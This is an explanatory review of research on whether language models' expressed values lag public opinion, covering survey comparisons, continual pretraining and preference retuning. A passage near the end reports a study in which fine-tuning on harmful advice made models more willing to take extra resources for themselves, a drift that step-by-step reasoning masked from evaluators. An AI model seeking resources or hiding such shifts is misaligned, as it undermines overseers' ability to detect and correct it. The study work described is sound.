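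A model succeeded if it turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey and travelled at least half the real distance around the turn. Models turned sharply enough in seven cases but also travelled far enough in only four: Claude and GPT on Japan, GPT on Indonesia and Gemini on Jordan. Claude turned at the right survey for Zimbabwe, by 150 degrees against a real turn of 146, but travelled only 19 per cent of the distance. The three largest turns were close to complete reversals.

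Saha and colleagues found that models also predicted change in 30 to 36 per cent of the pairs in which opinion had stayed stable. In the four countries that Daryani and colleagues classed as barely changing (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus), every model predicted more change than the surveys recorded, though four countries are too few for a firm conclusion. Both results fit the idea that models predict a mild, general drift for most societies, which would be too small for Bangladesh and too large for Colombia.

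### Family life and democracy

Results also differed widely between subjects, which the average ratio doesn't show. Among pairs with strong or very strong shifts, Saha and colleagues found that the models at least moved in the right direction 94 per cent of the time on questions about family. On democracy and political engagement, and on social inequality and work, they did so only 45 to 52 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give if opinion were equally likely to go either way.

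Models estimated attitudes to democracy much more accurately when those attitudes were stable. Both estimates were within 0.10 of the surveys in 71 per cent of stable pairs, the second-best result among the World Values Survey topics, but in only 17 per cent of pairs with strong shifts, the worst result. For family questions in the International Social Survey Programme, the figure for strong shifts was 40 per cent. The family questions were not easier, since their pairs had the largest average shift of any topic in that survey. Models also gave identical estimates for both years in 34 to 51 per cent of the large political and economic shifts, compared with 11 per cent for family.

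A plausible explanation is that people have written a great deal about changing families, and that the change has gone the same way in many countries. A model that had learned only that societies become more accepting of working mothers would often get the direction right. Attitudes to democracy have not moved in a common direction. Support for army rule rose in Bangladesh, for example, so a model that predicted progress everywhere would have been wrong there. Saha and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the shuffling test, in which two of the four models showed little sign of having learned when a particular country had changed.

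In the World Values Survey, the models' accuracy differed between regions mainly on attitudes that had shifted strongly. On stable attitudes, accuracy was 71 to 73 per cent for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. After strong shifts, it was 35 per cent for Western countries but 16 per cent for both the Middle East and North Africa and South and South-East Asia. The gap was much smaller in the International Social Survey Programme, with 30 per cent for Western countries and 23 to 29 per cent elsewhere.

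A developer who tested a model only on recent surveys, or only on American attitudes to marriage, would therefore overestimate how well it tracks opinion in general.

### What the surveys cannot measure

None of these studies measures value staleness, because their surveys stop too early to show what happens to a model's answers once public opinion changes after its training cutoff. ChronoCulture has no data after 2022. The latest survey that Daryani and colleagues used took place in India in 2023, and for most of their countries the last one was between 2017 and 2020. The models they tested in 2026 almost certainly learned from newer text than that. The studies therefore measure how well models represent a past that their training data covers.

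A lack of recent surveys can make a current model look outdated. Gallup found support for same-sex marriage in the United States at 67 per cent in 2018, 71 per cent in 2022 and 65 per cent in 2026. If a model correctly estimated 65 per cent in 2026, a test with surveys only up to 2022 would match it to 2018 and record a lag of four years. Any attitude that has started to reverse since the last survey creates the same problem, and nobody can tell from the older surveys how many have.

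Another disadvantage of testing models on old surveys is that a model's training data may include the results, since researchers publish them and journalists write about them. A model could match a survey by recalling its results, which would not help it estimate the results of a new one.

Daryani and colleagues, like Saha and colleagues, asked models to report other people's attitudes, so the answers give little indication of a model's own opinions. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring those, because their basic prompt did not tell the model to speak for a particular country. But it still asked for percentages, which a model can give even on a question where it would decline to take a side.

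There is little evidence on whether models' own answers express outdated opinions after their cutoff. The DeepMind experiments of 2021 tested how well models predicted later news articles, not what attitudes they expressed, and the exchange with Gemini about college admissions concerned a single court ruling.

A proper test would need several models with different cutoffs and a question that pollsters ask at least once a year. American views on immigration would suit it well, because the share who wanted less immigration fell from 55 per cent in June 2024 to 30 per cent a year later. In 2025, researchers could ask a model with a cutoff in mid-2024 and a successor with a cutoff a year later to estimate that share. If the first estimated about 55 per cent and the second about 30, the age of the training text would be the most likely cause. To test expressed values as well, researchers would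 have to ask both models whether immigration *should* decrease, and count refusals as well as answers.

### A model whose text stops in 1930

A few researchers have built models from historical text alone. The cutoff of such a model is known and very distant, so any trace of its period should be easy to see. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used one called Talkie. It has 13 billion parameters (internal settings) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its developers avoided the latest software for turning scanned pages into text because it can insert modern facts into old documents.

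Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 would take far fewer resources, but according to Yakura and colleagues, it doesn't reliably remove what the model learned from later text, particularly when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. This is also a reason to be cautious about the dated prompts in the survey studies. When a model gives almost the same answer for 1999 and 2022, it may have learned the older attitudes but be unable to set the newer ones aside.

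The team selected 12 questions from about 420 wordings in two long-running American survey programmes, Gallup's polls and the General Social Survey. Each question had to make sense to someone in 1930, still be relevant today, ask for a moral evaluation rather than a fact, and contain no openly moral vocabulary. The team then rewrote the questions as unfinished sentences. For example, a 1936 question asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. It became a statement about such a woman taking a paying job, with one blank for the verdict and another for the reason.

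A language model can complete the same sentence differently each time, so the team collected many completions for every item. They discarded any that were empty, circular or incoherent, and any that present-day readers could not understand or would have no chance of guessing. From the rest, they chose one completion per item, giving priority to the position Talkie took most often. This is a reasonable way to prepare material for an experiment, but the chosen answers provide little evidence of how consistent Talkie was, because the filters removed the strangest completions.

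The experiment measured people's views of the past. Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 adults in Britain and the United States and randomly assigned them to Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model, then tried to predict its verdicts and reasons on four of the items, with feedback after each attempt. Before and after, they rated how much people a hundred years ago had valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

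That fall suggests that participants found Talkie's answers less moral than they had expected from the period, though it is indirect evidence about the answers themselves. Participants knew the model was trained on text from before 1930, so some may have reacted to that fact rather than to its answers. Talkie is also much smaller than GPT-5.5 and loses track of long conversations more easily, and Yakura and colleagues accept that their comparison can't isolate the effect of the cutoff date.

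They also set out what a researcher should check before treating such a model as representative of its time. The researcher should compare its positions with evidence from the period and report how much later that evidence is than the training text. For Talkie, the comparison has to start late because the oldest poll question dates from 1936. The researcher should also check every part of the finished system for later material, not only the pretraining text. Talkie was post-trained to make it conversational, and participants used it through a moderated interface, either of which could introduce present-day attitudes.

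As Yakura and colleagues say, even a model that passed both checks would not show what people believed in 1930. It would reflect what people published and libraries kept, which leaves out most of the population. Measuring the effect of the date alone would require training two models of the same size in the same way, one on text up to 1930 and the other on text up to the present. Any large difference in their verdicts on the married woman's job would then come from their training text.

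## Does continued pretraining on newer text update a model's values?

Continued pretraining can shift the political positions in a model's answers, but researchers haven't yet shown that it brings them closer to current public opinion. Recent large experiments show that developers can keep a model's predictions of new text up to date for much less than it costs to train a new model, but those experiments didn't measure attitudes. The studies that did mostly used small models from 2018 and 2019, and they compared text from different outlets more often than text from different years.

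### How developers add newer text

In continual pretraining, a developer resumes pretraining an existing model on newer text instead of starting again with an untrained one. The text usually comes from web crawls, and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, publishes a new one roughly every month. The developer filters out junk and duplicates, loads the model's saved weights, and trains it to predict the next word in the new text.

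Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to fit the current text, and nothing in the basic procedure protects what the model learned earlier. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. It can affect broad abilities as well as facts, according to *When to Review* (2026), a paper on how to limit it. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing older text into each round of training. Developers can also penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for older text, or freeze the old parameters and add new ones, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Beyond Static Models*.

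Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested these methods on 114 Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024, adding them one month at a time. Each monthly round had a fixed number of tokens, B, which the team divided between new and old text:

tokens from the newest month = α × B

tokens from each older month = (1 − α) × B / (t − 1)

Here α is the share of new text and t is the number of months so far. The larger runs used 110 billion tokens for the first month and 330 billion for the other 113 months combined, or about 2.9 billion each. With α at one half, the 101st round would contain about 1.46 billion tokens of new text and 14.6 million from each of the hundred older months.

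After the update, the model can still only continue a text, so the developer has to repeat the post-training that turns it into an assistant. Resuming pretraining on the finished assistant would avoid repeating it, but ordinary web text would probably weaken the assistant's trained way of answering.

The table compares one monthly update with training a model of the same size from scratch in July 2024. The token counts come from experiments by Li and colleagues, who did no post-training, so the last row is what a developer could generally expect.

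| Step | One monthly update | Training from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text | One new month | All 114 months, most of them probably already on file |
| Pretraining | 2.9 billion tokens | 220 billion tokens |
| Replay | No extra training, but half of the 2.9 billion tokens are old text | Not needed |
| Post-training | About the same as for a new model | Needed in full |

The update needs about 1.3 per cent as much pretraining. At that price, post-training could become the larger expense, because it gets no cheaper.

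### The experiments of 2021

Researchers usually score updates by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( − average of log P(next word) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model typically gives the actual next word a probability of about 1 in 20, so lower perplexity is better.

On the largest news collection that Lazaridou and colleagues used, the model with the 2017 cutoff had a perplexity of 21.33 on later articles, 16 per cent worse than the 18.38 of a same-sized model trained on text up to the end of 2019. The gap was 8 per cent for scientific abstracts and 6 per cent for the smaller news collection. It was widest where text from 2018 and 2019 made up the largest share of the up-to-date model's training data.

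Larger models deteriorated just as much over time, and a smaller model with recent text could beat one that was 60 per cent larger but lacked it. Performance did improve when the old model took a few training steps on the new articles as it worked through them. On the smaller news collection, this cut perplexity from 110 to 66 for words that had only just appeared or become common, such as "Novichok". For all words together, perplexity fell only from 22.45 to 22.17, about a fifth of the way to the up-to-date model's score.

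In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (November 2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on labelled examples from one period and tested it on examples from another. They used eight tasks that require a judgment about a text, including naming the party of the American politician who wrote a tweet and guessing the star rating of a restaurant review. Over five years, the model's score could fall by as much as 40 points out of 100 on the party task, but by only one point on the reviews.

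Luu and colleagues then gave GPT-2 extra pretraining on unlabelled text from the year of the test. This helped much less than training on newly labelled examples from that year. It is probably the 2021 result most relevant to values, because it suggests that more text from a period does not necessarily teach a model the judgments of that period. But GPT-2 is small by today's standards, and none of the eight tasks required it to give an opinion.

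### Eleven years of web text

Li and colleagues compared continual pretraining with training a new model from scratch about every two years. The seven from-scratch models took 1.16 trillion tokens, 2.6 times the 440 billion of a continual run. The table shows the percentage difference between each method's perplexity and that of a model trained from scratch on all 114 months. All the models have 3 billion parameters. "Older" and "later" months are those before and after the newest month a model had learned from.

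| Method | Tokens (billions) | Older months | Newest month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 | +8.5 | −1.1 | +15.6 |
| Half new, half replayed, with gentler training over time | 440 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +16.6 |
| New model about every two years | 1,160 | −0.3 | +3.8 | +17.7 |

Replay almost eliminated forgetting but made predictions for the newest month slightly worse. Every method did badly on months after its training data ended, since no method can train on text that hasn't been written yet. On 22 standard tests of knowledge and language understanding, the best continual model in these runs averaged 50.1 per cent, against 50.6 for the model trained from scratch.

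Replay hurt performance on subjects that change quickly. On the documentation of PyTorch, a software library first released in 2016, training on new text alone came within 0.2 per cent of the model trained from scratch, while giving every past month equal weight made perplexity 12.6 per cent worse. On a question-and-answer site about mathematics, new text alone was 3.0 per cent worse and equal weighting was 2.5 per cent better. If the same pattern holds for attitudes, replay would help a model keep views that society still holds but slow its updating on views that have changed. Li and colleagues did not test attitudes, so this is conjecture. *When to Review* proposes replaying the examples that a model is losing fastest, which might bring back the attitudes that newer text was displacing.

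*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports less forgetting than the study in the first row of the table, but the two studies measured different things. Six existing models trained further only on text from after their cutoffs, and five of them also became more accurate on questions about the time before. Li and colleagues also found that, without replay, their models did well on facts from Wikipedia, including facts that had not changed. Successive crawls share many pages, so a model that trains only on the newest crawl still sees a lot of old text. This overlap probably protects old knowledge and may also protect old attitudes.

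Perplexity is a poor guide to whether a model has kept up with changes in meaning. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Luden (2023) trained T5 to define words as people used them in Twitter and Reddit posts. The model's definitions deteriorated more for words whose meaning had changed than for stable ones, but definition quality did not correlate with perplexity. A model could therefore predict this year's text well and still treat "queer" mainly as an insult.

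Continual pretraining isn't really meant to update a model's values. Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to refresh facts and specialist knowledge, and they leave changing preferences to later training on human judgments.

### Do the opinions move?

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, resumed pretraining two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used six collections of text, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections from both news sites and Reddit. Before and after this training, they scored the models on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score, from liberal to conservative, and an economic score, from left to right, each between −10 and 10. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I … with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a reply, and a separate program judged whether it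 agreed with the statement.

Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right, but most of the shifts were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average and its economic score by 0.90, while news changed them by 0.64 and 0.61. These average shifts are between 3 and 8 per cent of the scale. The largest shift the researchers highlight came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Adding more text and training for longer did not push the scores towards the extremes.

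Feng and colleagues also divided each collection at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump was first inaugurated, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. Most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre, which the team took as a sign that models can pick up growing polarisation. This is the most direct evidence that the date of added text affects a model's political positions, but it has several weaknesses. The team did not compare the shifts with survey results, so they may be larger or smaller than the change in public opinion. The collections were also partisan, whereas a normal update would mix left and right, and shifts in opposite directions might largely cancel out. The questionnaire also worked poorly for GPT-2. For example, its reply to a statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers was a remark about women entrepreneurs.

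Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) compared models with surveys in *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*. They started with BERT, a 2018 Google model trained on Wikipedia and books, and further trained copies of it, each on one week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio (about 384 articles per outlet). They rewrote survey questions from spring 2020 as fill-in-the-blank sentences, such as one on whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary", and had the copies complete them.

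The team correlated the models' scores for each answer with the share of the outlet's audience who chose it. The correlation was 0.27 for the original BERT and 0.46 after the extra training, which means the share of variation in the survey answers that the models accounted for rose from about 8 per cent to about 21. For consumer confidence, the overall correlation was only 0.10. It was 0.38 for questions about how the wider economy had changed, but −0.27 for questions about how people's own circumstances had changed, which people can answer mostly without the news.

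Chu and colleagues also trained a series of models on weekly coverage from the *New York Times*. The models' predicted share of the newspaper's readers who saw the virus as a minor threat fell from about 45 per cent in late January 2020 to about 25 per cent over the following months, roughly in line with the surveys. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a model following public opinion over time. However, the virus was new, so BERT had no earlier opinions about it to replace. Attitudes to marriage or religion, which are reflected in decades of text, would probably be harder to change. Chu and colleagues suggest that opinions shift more easily when people's initial views are weak, and they stress that their study does not show what caused the survey answers.

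Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used larger and more recent models in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces largely with AI. Both sets of articles covered the same 52,304 subjects. The copies then debated simulated users of different political leanings, and other models recorded how often the copies accepted the users' arguments.

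After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-leaning user than from a right-leaning one. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. Added text can therefore change how a recent model responds to political argument, even if the subject matter stays the same. But the two encyclopedias differ mainly in who wrote them and how, rather than when, and accepting a user's argument is different from answering a survey. The gap differed less between encyclopedias for the larger model, but two models are too few to establish that size makes a model more resistant.

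### Why newer text might change little

New text is a small share of what a model learns from. In Li and colleagues' runs with half replay, the new text from the final twelve months made up about 17.5 billion of 440 billion tokens, or 4 per cent. When they trained on new text alone, they got the best results with training steps about thirty times smaller than in the original pretraining. The share seems to matter for predicting text, judging by the three collections that Lazaridou and colleagues used. It is less clear whether it matters for opinions. Feng and colleagues came closest to testing this, and giving RoBERTa more partisan text did not keep moving it in the same direction. Forgetting also shows that a small amount of text can have a large effect if it comes last. A small share therefore probably limits the effect of new text more in a model trained from scratch, where it is mixed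 in with everything else.

Much of the new text also has old content. The overlap between crawls is well documented, and Li and colleagues found that models often predicted the Wikipedia facts of a given month best after training on crawls from years later. Newly written text can also repeat old views. An article written in 2026 about same-sex marriage may quote its opponents from 1996, and a model learns to predict the quotation along with the rest of the article. It is conjecture that this holds back changes in the values a model expresses, because none of these experiments separated text that reports an old view from text that endorses it.

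The people who write most also differ from the population. In the tweets that Luu and colleagues collected from American politicians, Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse was true. Party support among American voters changed far less. The gap between what people write and what the population thinks is therefore real, but its effect on updated models is untested. It could keep a model's values from changing, but it could also move them too far or in the wrong direction.

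Post-training may hide a change that pretraining made, for example if a developer trains the model not to take sides, but existing evidence gives this idea little support. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the training text of several open models with their positions on eight policy issues and finds a correlation of 0.88. The link held for most models both before and after post-training. If each issue counts as one data point, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98, and a correlation doesn't show that the text caused the positions. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) tests models on US Supreme Court cases and reports no significant correlation between the models' political leanings and those of their post-training data.

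Both results suggest that post-training does not simply replace positions from pretraining. But neither study followed one model through an update, so a small shift from a year of new text could still disappear when a developer repeats the same post-training.

### What a decisive experiment would compare

Researchers could test this by taking one model with a known cutoff and continuing its pretraining in two ways, on text from after the cutoff and on the same amount of text from before it. The older text serves as a control, since any additional training can change a model's answers. Luu and colleagues show why this matters, pointing to an earlier study of Reddit posts in which extra pretraining on text from the right period helped no more than ordinary extra pretraining on similar text. A third model, trained from scratch on everything up to the new date, would show how far the newer text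 could move a model at best. Every version would receive identical post-training, and researchers would question each one before and after post-training to see whether it hid the change.

The questions should include some on which opinion has moved sharply, some on which it has barely moved, and some on which it has reversed, so that a model can't do well by predicting a general drift. Researchers could then calculate how much of the change the new text accounts for:

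share captured = (updated model's estimate − control's estimate) / (newest poll − poll at cutoff)

The share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell 25 points, from 55 to 30 per cent. If the control still estimated 54 per cent and the updated model 46, the new text would have moved the estimate by 8 points, about a third of the actual fall. Each version would also have to give its own view on immigration.

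Li and colleagues' method could provide an easier first test, because it produces a new model every month. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration nearly doubled between June 2020 and June 2024. Researchers could give each monthly model from that period the same unfinished sentence about immigration and check whether the models' answers shifted in the same direction. The models are small and have had no post-training, so if their answers didn't change, it might only mean that they answer such questions poorly. Repeating the full experiment on a leading commercial model would need its developer's cooperation, because outsiders don't have the version from before post-training.

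## Can periodic retuning keep expressed values current?

Periodic retuning can change the positions a model expresses, sometimes within the first tenth of a training run, but it doesn't reliably bring them up to date. The human judgments that developers commonly train on contain little disagreement about values, and the usual safeguards against losing good behaviour also preserve attitudes that the public has abandoned. Researchers have tested one remedy, giving older judgments less weight, but only on simulated changes in opinion.

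### New judgments and new rules

Retuning repeats post-training. Developers can update its content by collecting new human judgments or by revising the written rules for how the model should answer.

The judgments are usually comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then look for a score, r, for each answer that predicts the raters' choices. The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

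P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores predict that raters will split evenly between two answers, and a one-point lead predicts that 73 per cent will prefer the higher-scoring one. Suppose raters compare two school enrolment forms, one with lines for "mother" and "father" and the other with two lines for "parent or guardian". If 73 per cent choose the second form, it scores one point more, and training pushes the model towards forms like it.

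A comparison dates from a particular month, and it also depends on which answers the rater saw, which usually came from an existing model. If both answers had been forms that asked for a mother and a father, raters who disliked that assumption would have had no way to show it.

Some developers publish their written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A developer can train on rules by having an AI model, instead of a person, judge which of two answers follows them better. The rules are as recent as their last revision, but a rule that requires respectful language doesn't list the respectful words, so the judging model has to rely on what it learned in its own training. A rule revised this year could therefore be applied with an understanding of "respectful" that is several years old.

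Ratings and rules also cover only the situations that somebody thought of. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) compares them to an incomplete contract, the economists' term for an agreement that can't provide for every eventuality. The enrolment form is an example of a gap that one extra rule would fix, but only after someone at the company noticed the problem.

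### Which training step sets the positions?

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through both steps. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. On a sample of 100 answers, its classifications matched the researchers' own 92 per cent of the time.

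Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' positions early. When the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a language model, the neutral share rose by only 1 percentage point, but the supportive share rose by 15.

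Those outcomes match the datasets. On the topics in question, 72.3 per cent of the WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets were built mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the positions were a side effect.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models on two popular sets of human and AI preference judgments. They found that the paired answers in these sets differed mostly in length, tone and style, and hardly at all in the position they took. To test the effect of answers that disagreed, they built their own set of 9,453 questions, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They then marked either the supporting or the opposing answers as preferred.

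The team used three training methods. PPO trains the model against a separate reward model and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. DPO learns directly from the comparisons and measures the model's answers against those of the starting model. SimPO resembles DPO but leaves the starting model out of the calculation. The table shows the change in the share of answers supporting immigration.

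| Comparisons used | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular dataset (UltraFeedback) | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Purpose-built, supporting answer preferred | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation can shift values if the data contains a clear contrast. On immigration, the evidence for this comes mainly from DPO, since neither of the other methods moved the model further with the purpose-built data than with the popular dataset. Even with DPO, when the team marked the opposing answers as preferred, the model moved only partway and opposition did not become its main position.

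They describe the changes from ordinary preference data as minimal, but that depends on what the changes are compared with. The largest change in their results, 0.27 towards supporting action on climate change, is slightly bigger than the 25-point fall in one year in the share of Americans who wanted less immigration. A side effect of that size could move a model's views well away from the public's, or bring them into agreement by accident.

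If these results also hold for larger models, hiring new raters every year to compare ordinary answers would do little to keep a model current. The raters might have up-to-date attitudes, but they would be choosing between two answers with the same outlook. New example answers would probably have more effect. However, developers often generate those with a model, as in both fine-tuning datasets here, and Bhatia and colleagues attribute the neutrality of WildChat to GPT-3.5's habits. A company that used WildChat in 2026 would be training its new model to answer like GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022.

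### Preserving old behaviour and replacing it

Researchers use the term continual alignment for post-training that continues as values change. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, divided the work into updating a model when society's values shift and adding the preferences of groups that it had not represented before. They noted that updating would require a model to unlearn outdated notions, and that researchers had not yet explored unlearning in training on preferences. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still called continual alignment the least studied of the three stages of continual training. Part of the difficulty shows in the objective that they use to summarise the field:

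loss = L + λR − μM

Training minimizes the loss. L measures how badly the model fits current preferences. R measures how far it has departed from earlier versions whose behaviour the developer approved. M is an optional credit for keeping or looking up records of past preferences. The weights λ and μ set how much R and M count.

Without the R term, a model might learn this year's preferences but stop refusing requests for help with weapons. But the term protects norms the public has dropped along with those worth keeping, because both are part of the earlier behaviour.

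A simplified version shows the problem. Let p be the share of a model's answers that take some position, "old" the share in the approved version and "new" the share that current raters want. If squared differences measure both the fit and the departure, and M is left out, then

loss = (p − new)² + λ(p − old)²

and the loss is smallest at

p = (new + λ × old) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the developer wants the model to favour lower immigration at the same rate as the American public, which was 55 per cent in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. Suppose also that the old version refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and that the new comparisons, from raters who like helpful answers, would reduce this to 90 per cent if nothing prevented the drop.

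| Behaviour | Old (%) | New (%) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours lower immigration | 55 | 30 | 35 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Refuses dangerous requests | 99 | 90 | 91.8 | 94.5 | 97.2 |

The setting that best protects the refusals leaves the model 20 points out of date on immigration, and the setting that nearly fixes immigration removes most of that protection. Real methods compare whole probability distributions, so the numbers would differ, but the same trade-off arises whenever a single λ covers every topic.

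The experiments with PPO suggest that this happens in practice. PPO's penalty for leaving the starting point works like the R term. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a model to prefer answers opposing immigration, the share of supportive answers fell by only 0.02. Positions moved further when they weakened the penalty.

A developer could use a small λ for topics on which norms have changed and a large one for everything else, but would first have to identify those topics. Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, in which a model loses behaviour that everyone still wants, from conflict, in which two norms can't both hold. They find that most existing methods deal only with forgetting. They suggest storing safety rules in a frozen part of the model and other preferences in a small part that developers can retrain. That would help with rules about weapons, but it is less clear where a rule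 about a reclaimed word such as "queer" would go.

### Giving older judgments less weight

Another approach is to keep the old comparisons and make them count for less. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to do this. Standard preference training treats every comparison as evidence of one unchanging set of preferences. If raters in 2023 and 2026 disagree, it treats the disagreement as noise and ends up somewhere between them. Son and colleagues instead let the scores in the Bradley–Terry model change over time and multiplied each comparison's contribution to the loss by

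weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the present, t is when the rater made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If time runs in months, last month's comparisons have a weight of 1, and each earlier month multiplies the weight by γ. With γ at 0.9, a comparison six months older than the newest has a weight of 0.53, one a year older has a weight of 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and one two years older has a weight of 0.08.

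Suppose a company collects the same number of comparisons every month for thirteen months, each between an answer that favours lower immigration and one that doesn't. Suppose also that the share of raters who choose the answer favouring lower immigration falls in even steps from 55 to 30 per cent, in line with the polls of June 2024 and June 2025. For a single pair of answers, the loss is smallest when the model's predicted share equals the weighted average of the monthly shares.

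| γ | Predicted share (%) | Error against the latest month (points) | Months of data in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 42.5 | 12.5 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 39.5 | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 | 32.1 | 2.1 | 3 |

The last column gives the number of equally weighted months that would produce an equally precise average, a standard statistical measure. A discount of 0.9 removes only about a quarter of the error, because most of the weight still falls on months when opinion was well above 30 per cent. A discount of 0.5 removes most of the error, but the result depends on about three months of ratings and could pick up a brief swing in opinion that is about to reverse.

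The same γ also applies to every topic. On abortion, where opinion has barely moved in the long run, a steep discount would throw away useful judgments for almost no gain. A separate γ for each topic would help, but the developer would need to know how fast opinion on each one was changing, and Gallup's figures show that past rates are a poor guide to current ones.

Son and colleagues report that their method clearly beat standard DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they did not. However, they simulated the drift. In some tests they labeled the comparisons with two existing reward models, which differ on matters such as safety and reasoning, and switched from one to the other suddenly or gradually. In others they used survey opinions from different groups of people and treated a change of group as a change over time. These tests show that the mathematics works when preferences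 change in a known way. Real opinion change is often smaller, affects only some topics, and may reverse, so a developer could see weaker results in practice.

The method also requires a date on every comparison, and the model stops updating once training ends. Son and colleagues acknowledge that people will later use a model that reflects their past preferences. Discounting older comparisons can bring the model close to the preferences in the newest judgments, but the gap between the model and people's current preferences then starts to grow again.

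### Do models go back to what pretraining taught them?

A retuned model might also return to the attitudes it learned in pretraining. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) claims that models "stubbornly regress to intrinsic biases" even after intensive post-training, a tendency it calls rigidity. If this is right, developers would have to keep repeating the correction, and each retuning might achieve less than it seemed to.

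The evidence they give for rigidity, though, is evidence of consistent mistakes, not of a return to pretraining. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji goes with a tweet, five times per question, and the models repeated their most common answer far more often than that answer was right. The gap was 0.39 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To show a return to earlier attitudes, they would have needed to test the same model before post-training, immediately after it and again later.

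Another part of their paper counts against a strong version of the claim. They propose correcting each value with the least resource-intensive method that works, first rewording the prompt and then changing the model's parameters if prompting has no effect. They report that this steers models towards the chosen values without harming their general abilities. If retraining works on the values most resistant to change, those values can't be permanently fixed. Bhatia and colleagues found partial resistance when they trained a model against its existing position, but that position had come from fine-tuning, and they did not study pretraining.

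The problem may instead be that a change in a model's tendencies doesn't always show in its answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them about unrelated matters, such as whether they would take extra resources for themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons step by step before answering, seemed unaffected until 90 per cent of its training examples were harmful. With the reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew.

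The experiment concerned harmful advice, not outdated attitudes, so it is only suggestive here. If attitudes behave the same way, a retuned model could give current answers with reasoning on and older ones when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. The experiment also shows that retuning on one subject can change behaviour on another, so a developer who updates a model's attitudes to immigration should also retest its other behaviour.

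### What changes from one release to the next

New releases usually combine newer text, new judgments and new rules, so outsiders can't tell which of them caused a change in expressed values. They can still check whether successive releases move in the same direction as the public. Zhang and colleagues compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, using 150,000 questions per model. Across releases of GPT, Qwen and Llama, the models' values shifted and the spread of their answers narrowed. Their measure of spread fell from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.080 for GPT-4.1. Not all recent models have a narrow spread, though. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.480.

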